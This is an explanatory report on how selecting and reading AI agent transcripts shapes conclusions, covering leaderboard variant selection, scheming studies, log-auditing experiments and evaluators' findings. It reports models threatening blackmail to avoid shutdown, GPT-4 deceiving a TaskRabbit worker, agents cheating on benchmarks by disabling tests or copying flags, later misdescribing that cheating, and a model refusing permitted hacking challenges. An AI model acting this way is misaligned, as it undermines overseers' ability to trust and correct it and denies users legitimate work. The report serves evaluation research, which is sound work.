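Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much higher, but their paper gives two different figures. The summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, while the body puts it at about 50 points from 20 variants.

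Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They describe the second pair of scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

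LMArena disputes most of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary, which Singh and colleagues set arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also says the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was noise.

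LMArena seems to be right that the simulation can't establish how many points any company gained in practice. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had an opportunity to select, but they couldn't measure the benefit. LMArena's point about overlapping intervals is a weaker reply. The scores of two identical models differ only by noise, but a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise.

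How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that picks the top scorer of 27 variants may get a better model as well as a luckier score, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Fresh votes remove the luck, so a reader who only wants to know how good the released model is can wait for more of them. But Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models in which the weaker family ranked higher because its developer tested many variants and the other developer tested one. More votes on the winner wouldn't reveal that, so a reader comparing the two developers would need to see the unpublished scores.

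Simon Willison made a similar objection on his weblog. LMArena had first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test score. Willison thought this missed the problem, since a company could test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. The unpublished scores would also have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

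The two sides also disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues call the policy unstated and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. LMArena was defending its own product, and Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, employs several of the paper's authors. Some of those authors began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed their own model to voters, as they disclose in the paper.

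Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time. LMArena offered a narrower change. If a company has tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but readers still can't see how the other variants did.

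### Striking transcripts of scheming

Researchers who warn about AI systems also choose which transcripts to show. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who test advanced models at the AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". One of their complaints is that much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal.

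Their main example comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. According to the report, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

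Summerfield and colleagues compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such signs without estimating how often an ape that signed a lot would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

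Repeated runs can turn up even rare behaviour, which supports the complaint. If a model does something alarming in 1 run out of 1,000, a researcher who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who runs it 5,000 times has a chance of more than 99%. The transcript would look the same if the model did this in half of its runs. Summerfield and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They discuss a study which reported that two models "often" hacked the game when they played chess against a strong program. One model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games and the other in 8%.

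Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected many of the replies to this criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, felt his work was "getting lumped in" with weaker studies, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of another criticised study, said the faults applied more selectively than a quick reader might think. He would like more rigorous experiments but expects researchers to keep needing quick exploratory ones too, because models change so fast. Summerfield and colleagues accept that speed and rigour can conflict, and think the field has leaned too far towards speed.

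A more fundamental defence is that one example can be enough. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne separates two uses of a test. An existence proof, meaning evidence that a model can carry out a threat, is enough to show that the threat is worth worrying about. But deciding how much effort it deserves requires knowing how likely a model is to carry it out in realistic use. As with the email claim in the last section, one authentic counterexample refutes "the model never does this", however the researcher found it.

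Summerfield and colleagues answer that even an existence claim needs replication if it is about a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

Researchers can also choose the scenario they run a model in. Mindermann's study, by Anthropic, produced transcripts in which models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, told Transformer that when a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one was the best way to reach the goal, though the model could always have accepted its replacement. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, said they had made it very clear that this was a stress test and not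 normal use. That is a fair defence of the study, but someone who sees only a transcript from the final scenario can't tell how many milder versions came before it or what the models did in them.

The critique could itself be read selectively. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited it as proof that such tests rest on a flawed methodology meant to "grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that not every criticism applied to every paper, that the field already had many examples of good practice, and that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. They also argue largely from examples, describing the faults as common without counting how many of the studies have each one.

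Members of the public also choose which logs to show. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) draws on conversations with AI systems that users had posted online, as screenshots or through chatbots' share links. The researchers scored each report and counted it as an incident if it got at least 5 points out of 9. They regard share links as highly reliable because users can't doctor the transcripts. But users are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so the number of incidents can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many conversations went unposted.

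### What a reader must know about a selected set

Suppose a reader receives one transcript in which an agent deletes a live archive. To judge how common this is, the reader needs to know how many transcripts this one was chosen from, what rule was used to choose it, and who applied the rule.

If the agent did this once in 20 runs, the rate is 5%, but if it did so once in 20,000, the rate is 0.005%. The total has to include every run that the reader could have been shown, including pilot runs and runs that used abandoned versions of the scenario or variants of the model that the developer never released. Developers and researchers may leave these out in good faith because they think of them as preparation for the test.

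A selection rule is usable if another person could apply it to the same pool and get the same result. Readers can count violations if the log's owner releases "every transcript in which the agent deleted a file outside its working directory," but not if the owner releases "illustrative examples." The timing of the rule also matters, because someone who has already read the transcripts can write a rule that selects the interesting cases, even unintentionally.

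Selected transcripts are likely to lean toward what the selector wants to show. A developer has reason to pick reassuring transcripts, a critic has reason to pick alarming ones, and a researcher may prefer those that demonstrate a point most clearly. Auditors can avoid relying on any of them by writing the selection rule and running the search themselves. If the developer has to run the search, for example to protect customers' privacy, auditors can ask for the number of matches as well as the matching transcripts, and check a random sample of the runs that didn't match.

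## Experiments on reading logs and on adding context

An auditor with every transcript still has to read them correctly. Researchers can test how well readers do this by using transcripts whose errors are already known, either because experts marked them or because the researchers planted them. Most of these experiments use a language model as the reader, since transcripts are long and expert readers are expensive. The results suggest that the reader's method, and giving the reader a few well-chosen facts, can matter as much as how much of the log the reader receives.

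### Marking the errors in 148 transcripts

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 transcripts from two agents, one that answered research questions by searching the web and one that fixed software bugs. The transcripts use a standard format that divides each run into spans, units of activity such as a single model call or tool call. The researchers gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, so that it would make more errors. The errors are genuine, but their frequency doesn't reflect normal use.

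Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read the spans in order. For each error, they recorded the span, category, evidence, description and impact. They marked 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. A first reading took about 30 minutes for a research transcript and 40 for a software one. Four rounds of verification brought the total to nearly two hours per transcript.

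Reviewers checked the annotations on 63 transcripts and changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between annotators. Such a review is a weaker test than having two people annotate the same transcript independently, because reviewers may be inclined to accept an annotation that is already there.

The annotators also checked nothing outside the transcript. If an agent faithfully copied a false figure from a web page, neither the annotators nor the models could have noticed. The test therefore leaves out mistakes that an auditor could find only with another record.

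The models had to list each error with its span and category. Location accuracy measures how well the spans they flagged match the annotators', and joint accuracy also requires the right category. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the research transcripts and 5.0% on the software ones. Its location accuracy was much higher, at 54.6% and 23.8% respectively. The 11% in the paper's abstract is the model's joint accuracy over both sets.

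Length was part of the difficulty. The software transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Scores fell as transcripts grew longer. Nearly every model also scored zero on "context handling failures", in which an agent loses track of something important from earlier in the run. To spot one, a reader has to connect two distant parts of the transcript, as an auditor does when checking an action against an instruction given hours earlier.

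### Newer models on the same transcripts

Those models are now well out of date, but the problem persists with newer ones. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave the TRAIL transcripts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When each model read a whole transcript in one pass, the best location accuracy was 33.6% on the research transcripts and 7.2% on the software ones.

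Madvil and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, with some context from neighbouring spans, and added checks on the run as a whole. Its location accuracy rose from 29.2% to 82.3% on the research transcripts and from 7.0% to 86.0% on the software transcripts. They conclude that the limiting factor is the method of reading, not the model's ability.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, found a smaller improvement with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading in one pass, it located 55% of the errors in the research transcripts and 21% in the software ones. These rates are about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's from more than a year earlier, if the two papers scored location the same way.

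Inside the researchers' own system, Sauron, the same model located 73% and 43%. Sauron works in steps:

1. An investigating model searches the transcript with small queries and proposes a claim, with a pointer to the entry that supports it.
2. A separate verifier retrieves that entry. It compares exact values mechanically and passes claims that need interpretation to a model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage.
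3. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it.

Sauron running on GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, still beat one-pass reading by GPT-5.6 Sol on every measure, at about half the cost. But naming the errors remained hard, and even with the stronger model, Sauron's joint accuracy on the software transcripts was only 10%.

The two sets of scores aren't comparable because the teams define location accuracy differently. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of annotated error spans that the reader found, while Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of flagged spans that the annotators had marked. Both teams present their definition as TRAIL's own. An auditor would want to know both numbers, because a reader that flags every span gets a perfect score under the first definition, and one that flags only a single blatant error can get a perfect score under the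 second.

Another reason to be careful with the jump to 82% is that some of it may have little to do with understanding the log. By TRAIL's counts, 383 of the 977 research spans contain an error, so picking spans at random should score around 39% under the second definition. All three new models scored less than that when they read in one pass, perhaps because they garbled the span identifiers or because the scores don't quite follow the stated definition.

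Both teams were also testing their own systems, and Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that built the one they tested. Still, both found that a model finds more errors when it examines a transcript in pieces than when it reads the whole transcript at once.

Guessing is a useful baseline for scores of this kind. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of transcripts from AI agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call. A rule that always picked that step would be right equally often without reading the transcripts. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* attributes the concentration of errors there partly to its harness, since the first substantive action in a run was usually a tool call.

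Guessing where the error is works less well on TRAIL. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always choosing the middle step gave the right answer for 10% of the research transcripts and 3% of the software ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never named the exact step, even though it had each step's name, status and attributes. An auditor told that a tool "locates 60% of errors" should therefore ask what a fixed guess would score on the same logs.

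### Telling the reader the correct answer

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied what the reader knew in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, whereas the TRAIL experiments gave every reader the same information. They collected logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, and asked a model which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step.

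This required a definition of responsibility. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. The agent and step responsible for a failure are those of the earliest decisive error.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating 184 failures. Unlike TRAIL's annotators, they had to look outside the log. When an agent failed to find something on a website, they visited the site to check whether it was there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those cases by discussion. The experiment's reference answers are therefore an expert consensus about what would have happened in a hypothetical run.

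The model, GPT-4o, read the logs in three ways: all at once, step by step until the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. It used each method both with and without the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed. The table shows the results for automatically generated teams of agents, whose logs have at most ten steps.

| Way of reading | Right agent, with answer | Right agent, without | Right step, with answer | Right step, without |
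|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 29.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 51.1% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 30.1% | 24.0% | 16.6% |

Without the correct answer to the task, GPT-4o was worse than a random guess at naming the step with all three reading methods. With the answer, two of the three methods beat a random guess, a large effect for what can be a very short addition to the input. The answer helped least when the model read the whole log at once, possibly because a reader who can see how the run ended already has some idea of what went wrong.

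Zhang and colleagues write that the correct answer helped in all cases, but their table has three exceptions. One is the whole-log reading above, where the model named the right step slightly more often without the answer. The other two involve Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. With repeated halving, the model named the right step in 6.9% of those logs with or without the answer. Reading step by step, it did so in 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. The percentages imply that there were fewer than 60 such logs, so the step-by-step difference is a single log. The sample is too small to show whether the answer helped, but GPT-4o clearly did very poorly on these longer logs, naming the right step in fewer than 9% of them with all three reading methods. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 13.8% on the same logs when it read step by step.

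The experiment is only a rough guide to auditing. Every log in the collection came from a failed run, so the model never had to decide whether anything had gone wrong. An outside auditor also seldom receives a correct answer. The nearest equivalent would be the user's instruction or the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and Zhang and colleagues didn't vary those. The exact percentages are also weak evidence of how current models would perform.

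### More text and more relevant context

Giving auditors more information did not always help in these experiments. In the table above, reading the whole log gave the best results for naming the responsible agent but the worst for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that blaming an agent requires an overview of what all the agents did, whereas a model looking for one step tends to miss it in a long text.

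*CodeTracer* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between raw logs and logs with added structure and tracing signals. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each searched for the errors in coding agents' runs under both conditions, with the same run directories and matched budgets. All three located the errors substantially better with the added structure, and the gains were largest on the harder runs, where the evidence was scattered.

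Sanayei and colleagues found that Sauron judged an agent's work more accurately with access to the transcript, but gained almost nothing from having all of it in view at once. They tested the system on 860 criteria and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed failures and false alarms. The full system scored 0.96. When they removed the transcript and left only the final state of the agent's environment, the score dropped by 0.15. When they put the entire transcript into the model's input instead of letting it search the transcript, the score rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled.

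Reading aids don't help every model. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared models running inside Claude Code, a scaffold for coding agents, with the same models working alone. The scaffold improved GPT-5.4's scores for locating errors and lowered most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Auditors who switch models should therefore retest their tools with the new one.

### Faults that appear only when two records disagree

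Some errors can't be detected from any single record. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, an agent tells its user that it has updated a spending report. The saved report puts the month's Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved, which appear only in the transcript, put them at $1,832.48. To catch the error, a reader needs both records and has to think to compare them.

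To test this, the researchers built 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent. One run in each pair was clean and the other contained a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or an action that silently had no effect. A reader's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of clean runs it flagged, so a reader that flags at random scores about zero.

| System | Without the transcript | With the full transcript |
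|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Gandalf | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Autorubric normally judges from the agent's final response, and Gandalf also inspects the agent's environment. Neither could tell faulty runs from clean ones without the transcript. The transcript supplied most of the information they needed, but Sauron, which searches both the transcript and the final state, scored higher, at 0.95.

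Part of the gap comes from faults in which the agent's claims contradicted the final state. Gandalf had the full transcript and could inspect the state, yet it scored −0.27 on these faults, meaning it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron scored 0.90. In the earlier email example, an independent record allowed the auditor to catch an omission, but Gandalf's result illustrates that a second record is of little use if the auditor doesn't check the first one against it.

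When researchers plant faults in a log, they know exactly where the faults are, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Sauron's designers also designed the faults it was tested on, and all the runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work. Sauron detected 97% of the planted faults, but it would therefore probably detect a smaller share of the unanticipated errors of an unfamiliar agent.

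Sanayei and colleagues also ran Sauron on 100 runs without planted faults, which people had graded on 2,586 criteria. Sauron disagreed with the human grade on 65 criteria. The researchers reviewed all 65 disagreements, and all but three were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Most often, Sauron took the wording more literally than the graders did. So with good records and a capable reader, most of the remaining disagreement was about the standard, and agreeing on the policy beforehand, as an auditable claim requires, would settle some of it.

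### Context for an auditor who runs new tests

The experiments described so far used existing logs, but some auditors also produce new ones by putting a model into situations where it might misbehave. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied whether extra material changes what such an auditor finds. They used Petri, a tool that automates these audits. An auditor model invents a scenario with simulated files and tool results, and a target model acts in it. Judge models then rate the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

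The researchers gave the auditor either a real codebase that it could use for inspiration, a set of transcripts of the target model on a benchmark for a similar behaviour along with the benchmark's abstract, or neither. They tested three behaviours with four pairings of auditor and target, and found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. For reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, the average scores were as follows.

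| Auditor and target | No resource | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase when they repeated the audits with the abstract but without the transcripts. The abstract told the auditor what the behaviour was and suggested how to provoke it. When they switched to another team's instructions for reward hacking and scored the results with the same judges, the transcripts made no difference. They found no convincing evidence that an auditor can use a target's past transcripts to improve its audit, at least in the form they tried.

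In that form, each transcript was labelled only for whether the behaviour had occurred. Slater and colleagues suggest richer annotation, such as marking cases where the target almost misbehaved. They also couldn't tell whether the auditors made any real use of the transcripts they opened. The experiment therefore shows that one paragraph of explanation accounted for most of an effect that had seemed to come from a large set of logs, but not that past transcripts are worthless to an auditor.

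This experiment also differs from the others in having no known right answer to check the scores against, because nobody knows how often Grok 4.5 hacks its tasks in ordinary use. A score of 9.1 therefore isn't necessarily more accurate than 1.3. The codebase might have lowered the scores by limiting what the auditor came up with, or by making the scenario so realistic that the target behaved better. In the second case, the low score would be the better guide to real use. Each average comes from about 20 audits, and no human judges checked the ratings. The experiment does show that an audit's result can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on the auditor's briefing, so readers of an audit report need to know what information the auditor had.

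### Human auditors

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors full research transcripts. Across 104 audits, the auditors distinguished sabotaged from honest work hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

None of the experiments in this section tested the effect of letting readers question the people who ran the system. An engineer could quickly say whether a server was live or which of two conflicting instructions applied, but might also be mistaken or have a reason to mislead. These studies give auditors no measurement to help them decide whether to insist on interviews as well as logs.

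## What evaluators have learned from reading test logs

In the experiments above, the researchers already knew where most of the errors were. Evaluators who read the transcripts of their own tests don't know this in advance, but they do know how the tests work. They have found that some pass rates made agents look weaker than they were, because of faulty tasks or refusals, and that others made agents look stronger, because of shortcuts. To find these problems, they usually needed something besides the agent's actions, such as the answer key or the rules of the task.

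### Faulty tasks at a simulated airline

τ-Bench Airline, a test by the company Sierra, has an agent work in an airline's customer service. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script. The agent has to talk to the customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and obey a written policy on matters such as refunds. A grader then compares what it did with an answer key.

The usual measure is pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

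C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

the number of ways to pick *k* successful attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts gets a pass^5 of 126/252, or only 0.5.

Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and got an average pass^5 of 20.8%. They then looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, since that pattern suggests a problem with the task. They used what they found to write a rubric for two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, a judge read the full transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key, and worked through three questions:

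1. Did the agent clearly break the policy? If so, the failure was its own.
2. Did it ignore what the customer had asked for? If so, the failure was again its own.
3. If it did neither, did the answer key contradict the policy or the database, or insist on one of several reasonable readings of the request? Only then did the judge blame the task.

The researchers later checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, which sometimes departed from the intended scenario. In one task it booked a new flight, and in another it confused the direction of a flight. The last eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth in the answer key that differed from the one the agent's tool returned.

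Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 was 40.0%, so the original score understated the agents' capability by nearly 50%. The two averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

Removing any set of hard tasks raises the average score, and this search started from tasks that agents failed. The finding therefore depends on the manual check having separated faulty tasks from merely difficult ones. That check has some independent support, because a team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, and both flagged 20. But the rubric covered only failed runs, so it couldn't catch a task that let a wrong answer pass. The researchers also removed the faulty tasks without repairing them, so the study doesn't show how the agents would do on corrected versions.

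A reader with only the transcripts would have missed most of the conflicts with the policy. For example, if an agent refuses to cancel a booking, the customer complains, and the grade is "fail", the agent looks unhelpful to a reader who hasn't seen the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to check whether agents gave in to pushy customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer was scripted to press for something the policy didn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks labelled by an AI judge, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

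### Refusals that counted as failures

Some agents failed because they hardly tried. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave each of nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. An agent had to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, and enter it with a "submit" tool that only checked whether the string was right. The institute kept the models anonymous and labelled them by developer, A or B.

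About 30% of the transcripts of one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology for being unable to comply. It usually typed the apology into the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times over 710 attempts. The refusals counted as failures in B4's pass rate, and UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the challenges it had refused. Another model, B5, triggered its provider's usage policy warning in 31% of attempts.

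Three older models gave up less bluntly. Between 20% and 60% of their messages on a set of unsolved challenges contained a claim that the task was impossible, a request for more information or instructions for the user.

An outsider could easily misread the many "user" messages in these transcripts that urge the agent to carry on. The scaffold inserted them automatically whenever the model produced a message without a tool call. A reader who didn't know this might think that someone was supervising the run and ignoring the agent's requests for help. The configuration could also mislead a reader. UK AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every model that supported it, but two of those models produced very little reasoning text.

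The evidence for B4's refusals is strong because UK AISI counted the messages in all the transcripts and found the same pattern when it searched a subset for fixed phrases. The figures for the models that gave up are weaker because they come from labels that GPT-4.1 assigned to a small subset of the transcripts, and the researchers only spot-checked those labels.

### Shortcuts that counted as successes

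Pass rates can also be too high. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The four figures in the table are lower bounds on the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution.

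| Test | Shortcut | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looking up newer code that contains the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks so that the tests pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (known vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

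These shares pool several models, which can hide large differences between them. According to CAISI, all the cases of disabled checks and similar tricks on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, o4-mini, which used them in 5 of 498 tasks, or about 1%. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench flags, and none guessed right.

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to use a particular vulnerability to send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was still responding, so the run passed.

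Anyone who knows the command line can read from the transcript what GPT-4o sent. To call it cheating, a reader also has to know that the task required exploiting a specific vulnerability and that the grader didn't check for it. CAISI ran into this problem when it built a review tool that combines three AI reviewers' scores for each transcript. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers in early versions struggled to infer from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution, and clearer task rules also reduced false alarms, though CAISI gives no figures for either improvement.

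The context a reader needs therefore depends on the question:

| Question about a run | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Did the agent issue this command? | The execution record |
| Did it disobey? | Also the full instructions, including the system prompt |
| Did it cheat on the test? | Also the intended solution and the scoring rule |
| Was its failure the task's fault? | Also the answer key and the data behind the tools |

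Cheating is not always the same as breaking a stated rule. CAISI found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags online. GPT-5 still cheated when it copied a flag from a walkthrough, because CAISI's definition of cheating depends on the evaluator's intent. On CVE-Bench, the rules were too broad. They banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code. A log reader who applied those rules strictly would have reported violations that CAISI didn't mind.

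UK AISI later used a definition of cheating closer to the written rules, covering actions that are outside a task's scope or explicitly prohibited by its rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, because UK AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked and used different tasks and models.

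The same analysis gives auditors reason not to rely on the agent's own words. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought. When UK AISI asked them afterwards about suspicious actions, they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. These answers are poor evidence that no cheating occurred, and also poor evidence of dishonesty, since some models may have misunderstood the rules.

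### When the label decides the result

A run's grade can be wrong before any auditor reads the transcript. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's table, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software. Each fix must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees, one to check that the bug is gone and the other to check that nothing else broke.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests were so specific that a fix could satisfy the bug report and still fail. A logged failure on one of these problems may therefore be due to a flawed test.

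The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. The share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably much lower than 59.4%, since OpenAI picked the problems its model kept failing. An AI developer also benefits from a finding that its model failed because the test was flawed, although Epoch AI, too, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These faults had survived a review in 2024, when OpenAI created the benchmark and three experts independently checked every problem to remove unfair ones. An unfair test may be easier to notice after watching a correct fix fail it than by reading the test alone. Other benchmarks have had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one benchmark by 16%, and overly strict numerical limits that understated Claude Opus 4.5's on another by 17%.

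In the SWE-bench audit, experts could at least establish which tests were faulty. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluators had to choose how to count runs they had already classified as cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it counted those runs. R&D World gives all three results.

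| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding cheating runs treats them as missing data, which is safe only if the cheating was unrelated to the tasks' difficulty. Here, discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that those tasks were among the most informative.

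The two higher horizon estimates, 71 and 270 hours, are also weak because they are mostly extrapolation. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

The 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum either, since METR would have counted any cheating it failed to detect as success. More transcripts wouldn't settle which number to use, because the choice depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone interested in how well the model works within the rules has reason to prefer METR's usual treatment, while someone worried about what it might achieve by any available means would look at the higher estimates, despite their uncertainty.

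### Seven steps from transcripts to a count

Reading a few transcripts can reveal a problem, but measuring how common it is requires labeling hundreds or thousands of them consistently. Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for this and illustrate it with refusals in hacking challenges. It relies on scanners, which are automated classifiers that search logs for a pattern, either by matching fixed text or by using a language model.

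1. Define the purpose of the analysis and gather the context of the logs. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made their test results invalid.
2. Put the transcripts in a database with consistent metadata, and decide what to do with incomplete runs.
3. Read some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling by length and score, and looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Their own reading turned up agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous".
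4. Turn the broad question into one with observable signals. "Why did the agent fail?" became "Did it fail because it refused?"
5. Build the scanner. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so the researchers asked a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against labels from human readers.
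7. Use the results, for example to rerun the refused tasks or to test whether refusals predict failure.

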